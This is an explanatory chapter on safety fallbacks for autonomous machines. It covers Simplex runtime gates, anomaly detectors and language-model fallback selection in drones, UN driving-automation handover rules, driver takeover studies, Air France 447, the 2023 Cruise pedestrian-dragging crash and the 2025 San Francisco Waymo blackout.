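Companies update learned controllers often, and proving the safety of the whole machine again each time would be slow. Simplex seems to make this unnecessary, because its proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is true. They consider a gate that approves or rejects each action the complex controller proposes, with a fallback that takes over after a rejection. The safety argument survives any replacement, even by a hostile controller, under these conditions:

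- The gate determines a whole set of permitted actions, and the set contains no unsafe action, except with a known small probability.
- Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback works from any state that the permitted actions can lead to.
- The complex controller can't reach the motors or brakes except through the gate, and it can't talk the gate into an exception, for instance by reporting high confidence.

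The probability of a safety violation is then at most the sum of three risks: that the gate's estimate of the machine's state is wrong at some point, that the gate allows something unsafe despite a correct estimate, and that the advance proof about the fallback fails. A gate that follows a fixed rule can eliminate the second risk. Classic Simplex is the special case in which the monitor's state estimate is exact and the complex controller proposes one command per check.

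A common way of certifying a gate violates the first condition. Engineers test each proposed action separately and accept, say, a 5% chance of approving an unsafe one. But many modern planners propose another action after a rejection, or generate dozens and use one that passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through after k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The chance stays at 5% if the test makes the same error on every proposal, but engineers usually can't count on that. An unchanged gate that was adequate for a controller making one proposal per check could therefore become unsafe after an update to one that makes 50.

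Wan and colleagues also proved a limit that no gate can avoid. Take an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, such as driving at normal speed on a wet road and on black ice. Let α be the chance that the gate permits it on ice, β the chance that the gate refuses it on the wet road, and δ a measure of how well the sensors can tell the two apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

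α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the two roads look identical to the sensors, a gate that permits normal speed on 95% of wet roads will also permit it on at least 95% of icy ones. With δ at 0.5, it will still permit normal speed on at least 45% of icy roads. A better algorithm can't tell the roads apart if the sensors don't pick up the difference. The car can drive slowly enough for ice on both roads or switch to its fallback. The operator can also restrict the car's operating envelope by keeping it off the road in freezing weather.

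### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Designers can plan for ice because they know about it. For situations they haven't thought of, they can at least use a monitor to try to detect that something is unfamiliar. Engineers call such situations out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the data used to build the system.

This differs from being outside the operating envelope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its envelope. A rare European sign is inside the envelope, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data. The delivery robot's flooded street was like the rare sign, because the training data didn't cover it.

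Monitors often detect unfamiliar situations by measuring how much a new scene resembles earlier ones. A model converts each scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. The monitor compares the new embedding with those from earlier trips on which the system worked well and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different.

Engineers have to decide how different from normal a scene must be to trigger an alarm. If they set the threshold so that 95% of normal scenes pass, about 5% of future normal scenes will cause a false alarm, provided that the future scenes resemble the old ones. A more tolerant threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real anomalies.

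*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) compared several detectors on simulated driving scenes, some with anomalies such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

| Detector | Anomalies detected | False alarms on normal scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from Mistral, a mid-sized language model | 95% | 5% |
| Embeddings from MPNet, a much smaller model | 69% | 5% |
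| GPT-4, asked directly | 74% | 19% |
| Image embeddings from CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| The same, set up on routes without any anomalies | 99% | 57% |

The last row shows how fragile a threshold can be. The scenery on the other routes was slightly different, and the detector treated this harmless difference as an anomaly more than half the time. The language models' figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers gave the models correct lists of the objects in each scene. A real car has to produce that list with its own cameras, and if its vision software mistakes water for tarmac, the list will look normal.

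Even the best of these detectors would raise mostly false alarms if real hazards were rare. If one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate produces more than 500 false alarms for each anomaly it finds. A car that stopped for every alarm would be useless, so it needs a way to decide which alarms matter.

### AESOP: keeping the options open

Sinha and colleagues give this task to a large language model in a system called AESOP. Language models are foundation models, which learn from very broad data and can often interpret situations a robot's designers never considered. But they are slow, and a drone can't stop in midair every time it waits for an answer.

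AESOP therefore works in two stages. A fast detector compares embeddings, as described above. When it raises an alarm, a language model receives a description of the scene and either lets the flight continue or picks one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field or a car park. Meanwhile, a planner keeps every fallback within reach for as long as the answer may take, usually by slowing the drone down. If the answer arrives within the time limit, the drone is mathematically guaranteed to reach the chosen place, provided that the model of its motion is accurate.

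In 500 simulated flights, AESOP, which plans for the time the language model takes to choose a fallback, reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded 15% of the time.

The 100% figure doesn't show that the language model chose well. In a separate test on an air taxi's anomalies, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognised 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones. Missed dangers are the more serious error, because an unnecessary landing in a field is a nuisance but continuing towards a burning rooftop could be fatal. If the Mistral embeddings' 95% detection rate in the driving tests also applied to the air taxi, and the two stages failed independently, together they would catch about 85% of dangerous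 anomalies.

The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When the researchers queried GPT-4 from the drone's onboard computer, using step-by-step reasoning, it took almost 19 seconds on average to answer. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would travel about 47 m in that time, instead of 4 m. Their real drone used the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about 3 seconds. Newer models respond faster, but a drone still can't query a model in a data centre if it has lost its connection. Sinha and colleagues also left open what the drone should do if the answer comes too late.

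### FORTRESS: thinking before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a later system from the same research group that does the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, a model that handles images and text looks for places that match a description such as "empty flat roofs" and stores their coordinates. Another model lists the kinds of danger the drone might meet, such as people nearby or high temperatures. FORTRESS then uses embeddings to check whether the objects at a spot resemble one of these dangers more closely than safe scenes do. This lets it distinguish a harmless ladder from a person on a ladder, whom the robot might injure.

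When a separate runtime monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS plans a path that avoids dangerous spots and leads to one of the stored places. If it can't find a safe path, it tries another place. In a test on a real drone, the work done before the alarm took about 6 seconds for finding landing places and between 4 and 16 seconds for listing dangers, depending on the model. After the alarm, the danger check took about 0.01 seconds and the path planning 1.3 seconds. That is fast enough for a slow drone, but the car in the braking example would cover 19 m in that time, which is about its braking distance on a dry road.

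Ganai and colleagues also tested FORTRESS's danger check on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. With the best embedding model, it recognised 82% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. With another embedding model, it recognised only 51% of the dangerous scenes. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked directly about each scene, recognised all of the dangerous ones but flagged 30% of the safe ones. Ganai and colleagues rank FORTRESS higher because they average the accuracy on safe and dangerous scenes. An operator who worries more about injuring a worker than about delays could reasonably prefer o4-mini, if the robot could wait nearly 3 seconds for each answer.

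In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe landing on a roof more than 90% of the time and failed only when every roof had something dangerous on it. A version of AESOP without the danger check planned paths close to a rooftop party and a fire engine. A third system, which avoided every object it detected, often found no path.

Foundation models are an unusual choice for a fallback, because in Simplex the fallback is the part that engineers have verified. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such models should assist but not directly control a machine, with a Simplex layer and a verified controller underneath. AESOP comes fairly close to this, because its language model can only choose from fallbacks that the planner has kept within reach. FORTRESS relies on learned models for more of the decision, including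 where to land and what to avoid. It also depends on the drone's object detectors both to describe the scene and to find dangers. If the detectors miss people on a roof, FORTRESS may treat the roof as empty and send the drone there.

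## Handing control back to a driver: UN Regulation 157

On motorways, some car makers use the driver as the fallback. The car drives itself while the driver watches a film on the dashboard screen, then the driver takes over when the car signals. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out this handover for cars with an automated lane keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without help. The first version, in force since 22 January 2021 according to United Nations treaty records, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

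The system may drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather must be suitable, the system must have found no fault that affects safe operation, and the driver must be in the seat, belted and available. If one of these conditions lapses, the car generally has to start a transition demand, a formal request that the driver take over. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, require the driver to supervise them all the time.

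Regulation 157 divides exits from the envelope into planned and unplanned events. A planned event is one the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway. The car must demand that the driver take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver never responds. An unplanned event is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely", such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The car must start the demand as soon as it detects such an event.

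An "unplanned" event is therefore still of a type that was foreseen. The manufacturer has to declare which types of situation will trigger a transition demand, and these can't include situations nobody thought of.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

An ordinary handover at 130 km/h runs like this if the driver doesn't respond:

- At 0 seconds, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration and stops the film. It keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it.
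- By 4 seconds at the latest, it steps up the warnings and adds a vibration or jolt if it hasn't already used one.
- At 10 seconds at the earliest, it begins the minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
- At about 19 seconds, if it brakes at that rate, it comes to a standstill. The system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until the next engine start.

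| Speed | Distance in 4 s | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 111 m | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down in the first ten seconds needs more than half a kilometre to stop. It can plan for that distance when approaching a motorway exit on its map. But if it first detects roadworks 300 m ahead, it reaches them in just over eight seconds, before the manoeuvre has begun.

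The car can't rely on the handover to avoid a crash. The system must keep driving safely while it asks the driver to take over, and it must be able to stop short of a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed. It must also lower its maximum speed when rain or a weak sensor reduces its detection range.

An imminent collision overrides the sequence. Regulation 157 defines it as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 130 km/h, a collision with a stationary obstacle becomes imminent at roughly 130 m. The car must then brake, fully if necessary, or swerve at once, and it may delay the handover until the danger has passed. It may also suppress a driver's input if that input caused the danger.

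Severe failures are another exception. If the car loses electrical power or a tyre suddenly deflates, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. Because the system may no longer meet its normal requirements at that point, Regulation 157 requires only that it aim for a safe transfer to the driver.

A car could comply with the regulation's time limits and still travel for 55 seconds, almost 2 km at top speed, before it began to stop for a driver who had fallen asleep. The car checks for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movement, and each sign may be up to 30 seconds old. It may then warn the driver for 15 seconds before it demands that the driver take over, and this demand lasts at least another ten seconds. The delay is harmless as long as the system is working well, but during that time the car has no human fallback.

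When a driver responds to the demand to take over, the car checks for a hand on the wheel and for eyes or head directed at the driving task, but it can't detect whether the driver understands why the system is handing back control.

### Regulation 185 and cars without a driver

Regulation 157 does not cover cars with nobody in the driving seat. The UN's vehicle forum adopted broader rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, and these do cover such cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the rules the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

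The rules in draft Regulation 185 aren't in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, states that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the treaty has 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to stop the draft. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. An official told the news agency AFP that the regulation should take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to the treaty, but they backed the same requirements under a second agreement, which doesn't oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

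*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two classes of system. The first needs a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, and the car must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If the person is absent or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition. The second works without a fallback user, so the car must reach that condition itself every time.

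The standard for that stop is less settled. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering society SAE, proposes wording under which both classes must aim to stop in a safe place, within the traffic rules, after leaving their operating envelope. The proposal was meant to correct draft guidance that had suggested a lower standard for cars without a fallback user. *ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records that the drafting experts recommended leaving out an explanation of how the two classes' fallbacks differ, because they hadn't fully explored the matter. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in July the experts postponed the problem of a car that stops in a bad place and so contributes to a collision. Britain has since raised the related problem of what a car should do when expected remote assistance doesn't come.

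The new rules also have gaps for cars with a driver. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed adding requirements for escalating warnings and for films and similar activities to stop automatically, both of which Regulation 157 already requires in some form. They also want a car to stop by itself if there is too little time for a safe handover, rather than pass control to an unprepared person. The group that will consider these changes is due to first meet on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

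China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, imposes a similar duty. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if the fallback user fails to take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it.

### How fast and how well people take over

Ten seconds seems generous compared with the takeover times usually measured in experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

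*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links takeover alerts to 65% shorter takeover times. Head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, cut the time by 15%, and takeovers were also faster in heavier traffic. Both reviews support Regulation 157's requirement that a takeover demand never be purely visual.

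But average takeover times are a poor guide to whether ten seconds is enough. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a slow average also had a wide spread, so a distracting film may delay the slowest drivers much more than the typical one. Marieke Martens and Bo Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. If one driver in a thousand needs more than ten seconds, a fleet that makes 10,000 takeover demands a day will depend on the minimal risk manoeuvre ten times a day.

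Martens and Zhang also stressed that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. So the shorter times in urgent situations aren't necessarily better, since they may only show that people had no time to look around first.

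Drivers take far longer to regain good control than to put a hand on the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off, though they did better when they could predict the switch. At 130 km/h, a car covers well over a kilometre in that time. An unsteady driver can usually stay in the lane, so is not necessarily dangerous for that whole distance. But if a transition demand ends at a sharp bend or a lane closure, the driver has to steer precisely when least able to do so.

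Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, which are poor at reproducing the conditions that matter in a rare emergency. People in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, and they usually expect something to happen within the hour, whereas an owner may use the system for months without a single demand to take over. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so results from practised participants probably overestimate how quickly an owner without practice would respond. Simulators also can't show how often people will fall asleep, or how they will treat a real demand after twenty unnecessary ones. Some of the bias could run the other way, since a person in real danger may try harder, but designers can't count on that.

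### Air France 447

Pilots train for handovers, and in cruise they usually have minutes to sort out a problem. The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows that training and time may still not be enough. This account follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers received conflicting speeds. The autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control. The conflicting speeds also caused the flight controls to switch to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the usual protection against stalling. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

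About a second after the autopilot disconnected, one co-pilot announced that he had the controls. Judged by reaction time alone, this was an excellent takeover. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board. Valid airspeeds had returned within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling or close to it.

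The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled. The captain came back after about a minute and a half and couldn't make sense of the situation either. The stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeeds.

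One hidden cause had thus removed the autopilot, the protection behind it and some of the information the human fallback needed. Having three probes didn't help, because the ice affected them together. But the BEA also studied 13 earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise, and those crews kept control of their aircraft. A shared cause makes a human fallback more likely to fail, but not certain to, and training can change that likelihood.

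### Should the machine hold steady first?

The Air France 447 accident seems to be a good argument for a restricted automatic mode. The autopilot could have kept the nose angle and engine power fixed for a minute, instead of disconnecting, while the crew worked out what had happened. Ice in the pitot probes didn't affect the separate instruments that measured the nose angle. Under the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots were already supposed to set a fixed nose angle and power by hand.

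Regulation 157 uses a similar idea for cars, because the system continues to drive during the transition demand. The system can improve on this by also slowing down. Suppose a car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from 130 to 80 km/h as soon as the demand begins. It travels 270 m in the first ten seconds instead of 361 m, and if nobody responds, it stops after 332 m instead of 524 m. The driver has just as long to look around and the car needs much less road, but faster traffic behind has to react.

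The objection is that a system that can no longer interpret its surroundings may be unable to hold anything steady. Flight 447 supports this too. The flight director, a pair of bars on the pilots' displays that indicate how to steer, vanished and reappeared several times during the emergency. When the bars returned, they indicated nose-up inputs, and the BEA thought they might have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling back. Automation that was only partly working may therefore have given the crew harmful guidance.

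Whether a restricted mode works therefore depends on what has failed and on what the mode needs in order to run.

| What goes wrong | What holding steady requires | Can the machine do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice blocks an aircraft's airspeed probes in cruise | Nose angle and engine power | Yes, from other instruments |
| One of a car's sensors fails | The lane and the traffic ahead | Probably, if the remaining sensors cover both |
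| A car misreads temporary lane markings at roadworks | The correct path | No, it would follow the wrong line steadily |
| A car loses its main power supply | Steering and brakes | Only with a separate supply |

The roadworks case is the worst for a driver. If the car detects that something is wrong, ten more seconds of automatic driving may take it 361 m along the wrong line. If it doesn't, the driver gets no demand at all. A steady mode therefore works well when a component fails but poorly when the car misreads the road. Designers need to decide in advance which faults the mode may cover, much as engineers using Simplex have to prove where the backup controller can recover. For other faults, the car has to brake early, while it still has some reliable input, such as a distance sensor that doesn't depend on lane markings.

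A separate dispute concerns what the car may do after the driver takes over. Regulation 157 forbids it from switching automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, which keeps it clear who is driving. The car may still fade out its steering support, and it must leave emergency braking on. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a German-British proposal of December 2025 to let automated driving fall back to assisted driving instead. That would help a driver whose steering is unsteady, but a driver who thinks the car is still driving itself could be worse off than one with no help.

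Canada and its partners want Regulation 185 to go further. Under their proposals, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, the car would reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and it could take control back if the driver wasn't driving safely. Merat's results support the gradual reduction. Taking control back is riskier, because the car would assess the driver with the same sensors and software that led it to request the handover. If the driver steered around a barrier that the car hadn't detected, the car would register this as leaving the lane for no reason. Retaking control is easier to defend when the reason for the handover had nothing to do with how the car detects the road, such as the planned end of a motorway, and the driver isn't fully awake.

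## When stopping or pulling over does harm: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco blackout in 2025

A robotaxi has no driver to hand control to. If it can't continue, it can stop where it is, pull over, or ask remote staff for help, and in San Francisco all three have gone wrong. In 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. During the 2025 blackout, hundreds of Waymo cars remained stopped when they should have moved.

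### Nine seconds at Fifth and Market

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto it against a "Do Not Walk" signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 35 km/h without braking, which threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

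Cruise (2024) published two outside investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent into the crash. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The table follows his version and counts time from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

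| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software commands braking and a swerve to the right |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 30 km/h and records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
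| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds make the software end the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 m from its first stop |

Exponent and Koopman judge the first impact differently. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the woman if its software had commanded braking as soon as she landed in the lane, but thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the missed chance to brake. The car had been tracking her for more than half a minute, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. It had kept accelerating while she was in its lane because it predicted she would leave before it arrived.

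They agree about the second movement. Exponent conceded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### The right manoeuvre for a different crash

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to collisions by themselves. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay put in others, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

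To locate the impact, the software used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the collision. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors detected little more than one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software ranked a side impact as less severe and selected an "outermost lane stop", a pull-over to the edge of the road.

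The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could probably have stayed where it was even after this mistake. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the car's position and moved it to find a better one.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback did what its designers intended for a minor side collision away from the kerb, but that was not what had happened. Although the car had recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently, its software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person after a collision. This precaution didn't help because the car was wrong about where she was.

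The choice of fallback thus depended on the same object tracking that had just lost the woman. The dragging ended when wheel sensors detected one wheel turning out of step with the others, and the software stopped the car without identifying the cause. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres while searching for a place to stop. A wheel sensor can't recognise a person, but it doesn't share the lidar's blind spot, so it was more useful here than a second check of the same tracking data.

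Cruise also had a hierarchy of end states, much like the hierarchy of minimal risk conditions that Gyllenhammar and colleagues proposed. It had five levels:

- With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift.
- With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it completed the trip under stricter limits if necessary and returned to base.
- With a fault that put its driving at risk, it pulled over.
- If it lost part of its main driving function, it slowed gradually and steered clear of places such as junctions.
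- If it lost all of that function, it stopped quickly in its lane.

The levels rank how well the car can still drive. When the Cruise car first stopped, it could drive perfectly well, so nothing in the ranking counted against pulling over. Pulling over was dangerous because a pedestrian was trapped under the car, and the ranking covers only the car's own faults.

A person might have supplied the missing information, but the car paused for only a twentieth of a second before setting off again. Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds, and one later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the staff, and that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear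 the road quickly because it had been criticised so much for earlier strandings in traffic.

### The software fix and the end of Cruise

Cruise's engineers asked the next day whether to ground the fleet until they had made the cars better at detecting people underneath them or beyond the area very close to them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Three weeks later, Cruise estimated that the same flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day (an invented figure), that would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

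California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver on board. Two days after the suspension, Cruise withdrew its driverless fleet everywhere.

The safety recall followed on 2 November and covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise said that with the new version, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The supervised test cars already had the update, and the driverless cars were to receive it before they returned to service. The filing describes the remedy only as an update to the collision detection subsystem, so an outsider can't tell whether a car would also stay put if it trapped someone in a collision from the side or from behind.

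Misrepresenting the crash did Cruise at least as much damage as the crash itself. On 3 October its staff tried to play officials a video that included the dragging, but poor internet connections interrupted it in several meetings, and the staff didn't mention the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left it out. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement's terms.

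Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and concentrate on driver assistance for private cars.

### Seven thousand dark signals

Koopman's advice to wait for remote staff suits a single car after a collision, but it works badly when a whole fleet requests help at the same time, as Waymo found on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

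Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may still request a "confirmation check" from remote staff before it crosses.

Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. During the blackout its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests spiked and a backlog formed. Cars stood waiting for answers at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo says this added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. It suspended the service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately.

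The figure of 7,000 is weaker evidence of the cars' ability than it seems, because Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings followed a human confirmation. The cars probably had the most trouble at the junctions where they requested one. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where their signals took precedence over the four-way-stop rule.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, recorded more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the same number for cars held up for two minutes or more. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. The Voice of San Francisco counted almost 1,600 "stoppages", which suggests that the number counts stops, not cars, and that some cars stalled repeatedly. If most of the stops were at dark signals,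 there was roughly one long stop for every five successful crossings.

Most of these stops were only a nuisance, but SFCTA lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At a state regulator's conference in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

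Firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way can phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move it, but this fallback also failed. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline, so the hotline was least available when the most cars were stranded.

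### How the backlog grows

A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's staff can answer 50 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a blackout raises the number received to 80 a minute, the queue grows by 30 requests a minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 18 minutes.

| Requests per minute | Queue after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
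|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Almost none |
| 45 | None | Very short |
| 55 | 150 | 3 minutes |
| 80 | 900 | 18 minutes |

A team can therefore look well staffed on every ordinary day, at up to 45 requests a minute, without showing how it would cope with 55. Even after a half-hour surge ends and requests fall back to 20 a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the queue.

A real queue would eventually level off, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. With about 1,000 cars in the city, a queue of 900 would mean nearly all of them had stopped.

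KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough if each car rarely needs help and the cars need it at different times. If 1,000 cars in one city needed help at once, each operator would have about 14 requests to answer, even if all 70 were on duty and no cars elsewhere needed help. City supervisors doubted that operators as far away as the Philippines could handle a local emergency. Waymo replied that the operators' location had made no difference in the blackout, which is plausible because the backlog would have been much the same with all of them in San Francisco.

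Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the way a company manages its queue can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. He pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car can't use an answer while the car blocking it is still waiting for one. If a third of the 50 answers each minute went to boxed-in cars, which then had to ask again, the queue after 15 minutes would be 700 requests instead of 450, and a new request would wait 14 minutes instead of 9. To prevent this, the company has to release the car at the front first, so its system must treat the cars as a group. Smith thought this might be difficult for an industry that tends to treat each car as independent.

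Smith also mentioned a possible problem that more staff wouldn't solve. Even if an operator answers promptly, the car may stay stopped, because its own software determines whether to follow the operator's advice.

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The invented numbers support his view. If Waymo had suspended service after 10 minutes, and requests had then dropped back to 20 a minute, the queue would have peaked at 300 and cleared 10 minutes later. In reality, the drop would be slower because cars already on the road would have to cross more dark junctions to get home, unless they could park nearby.

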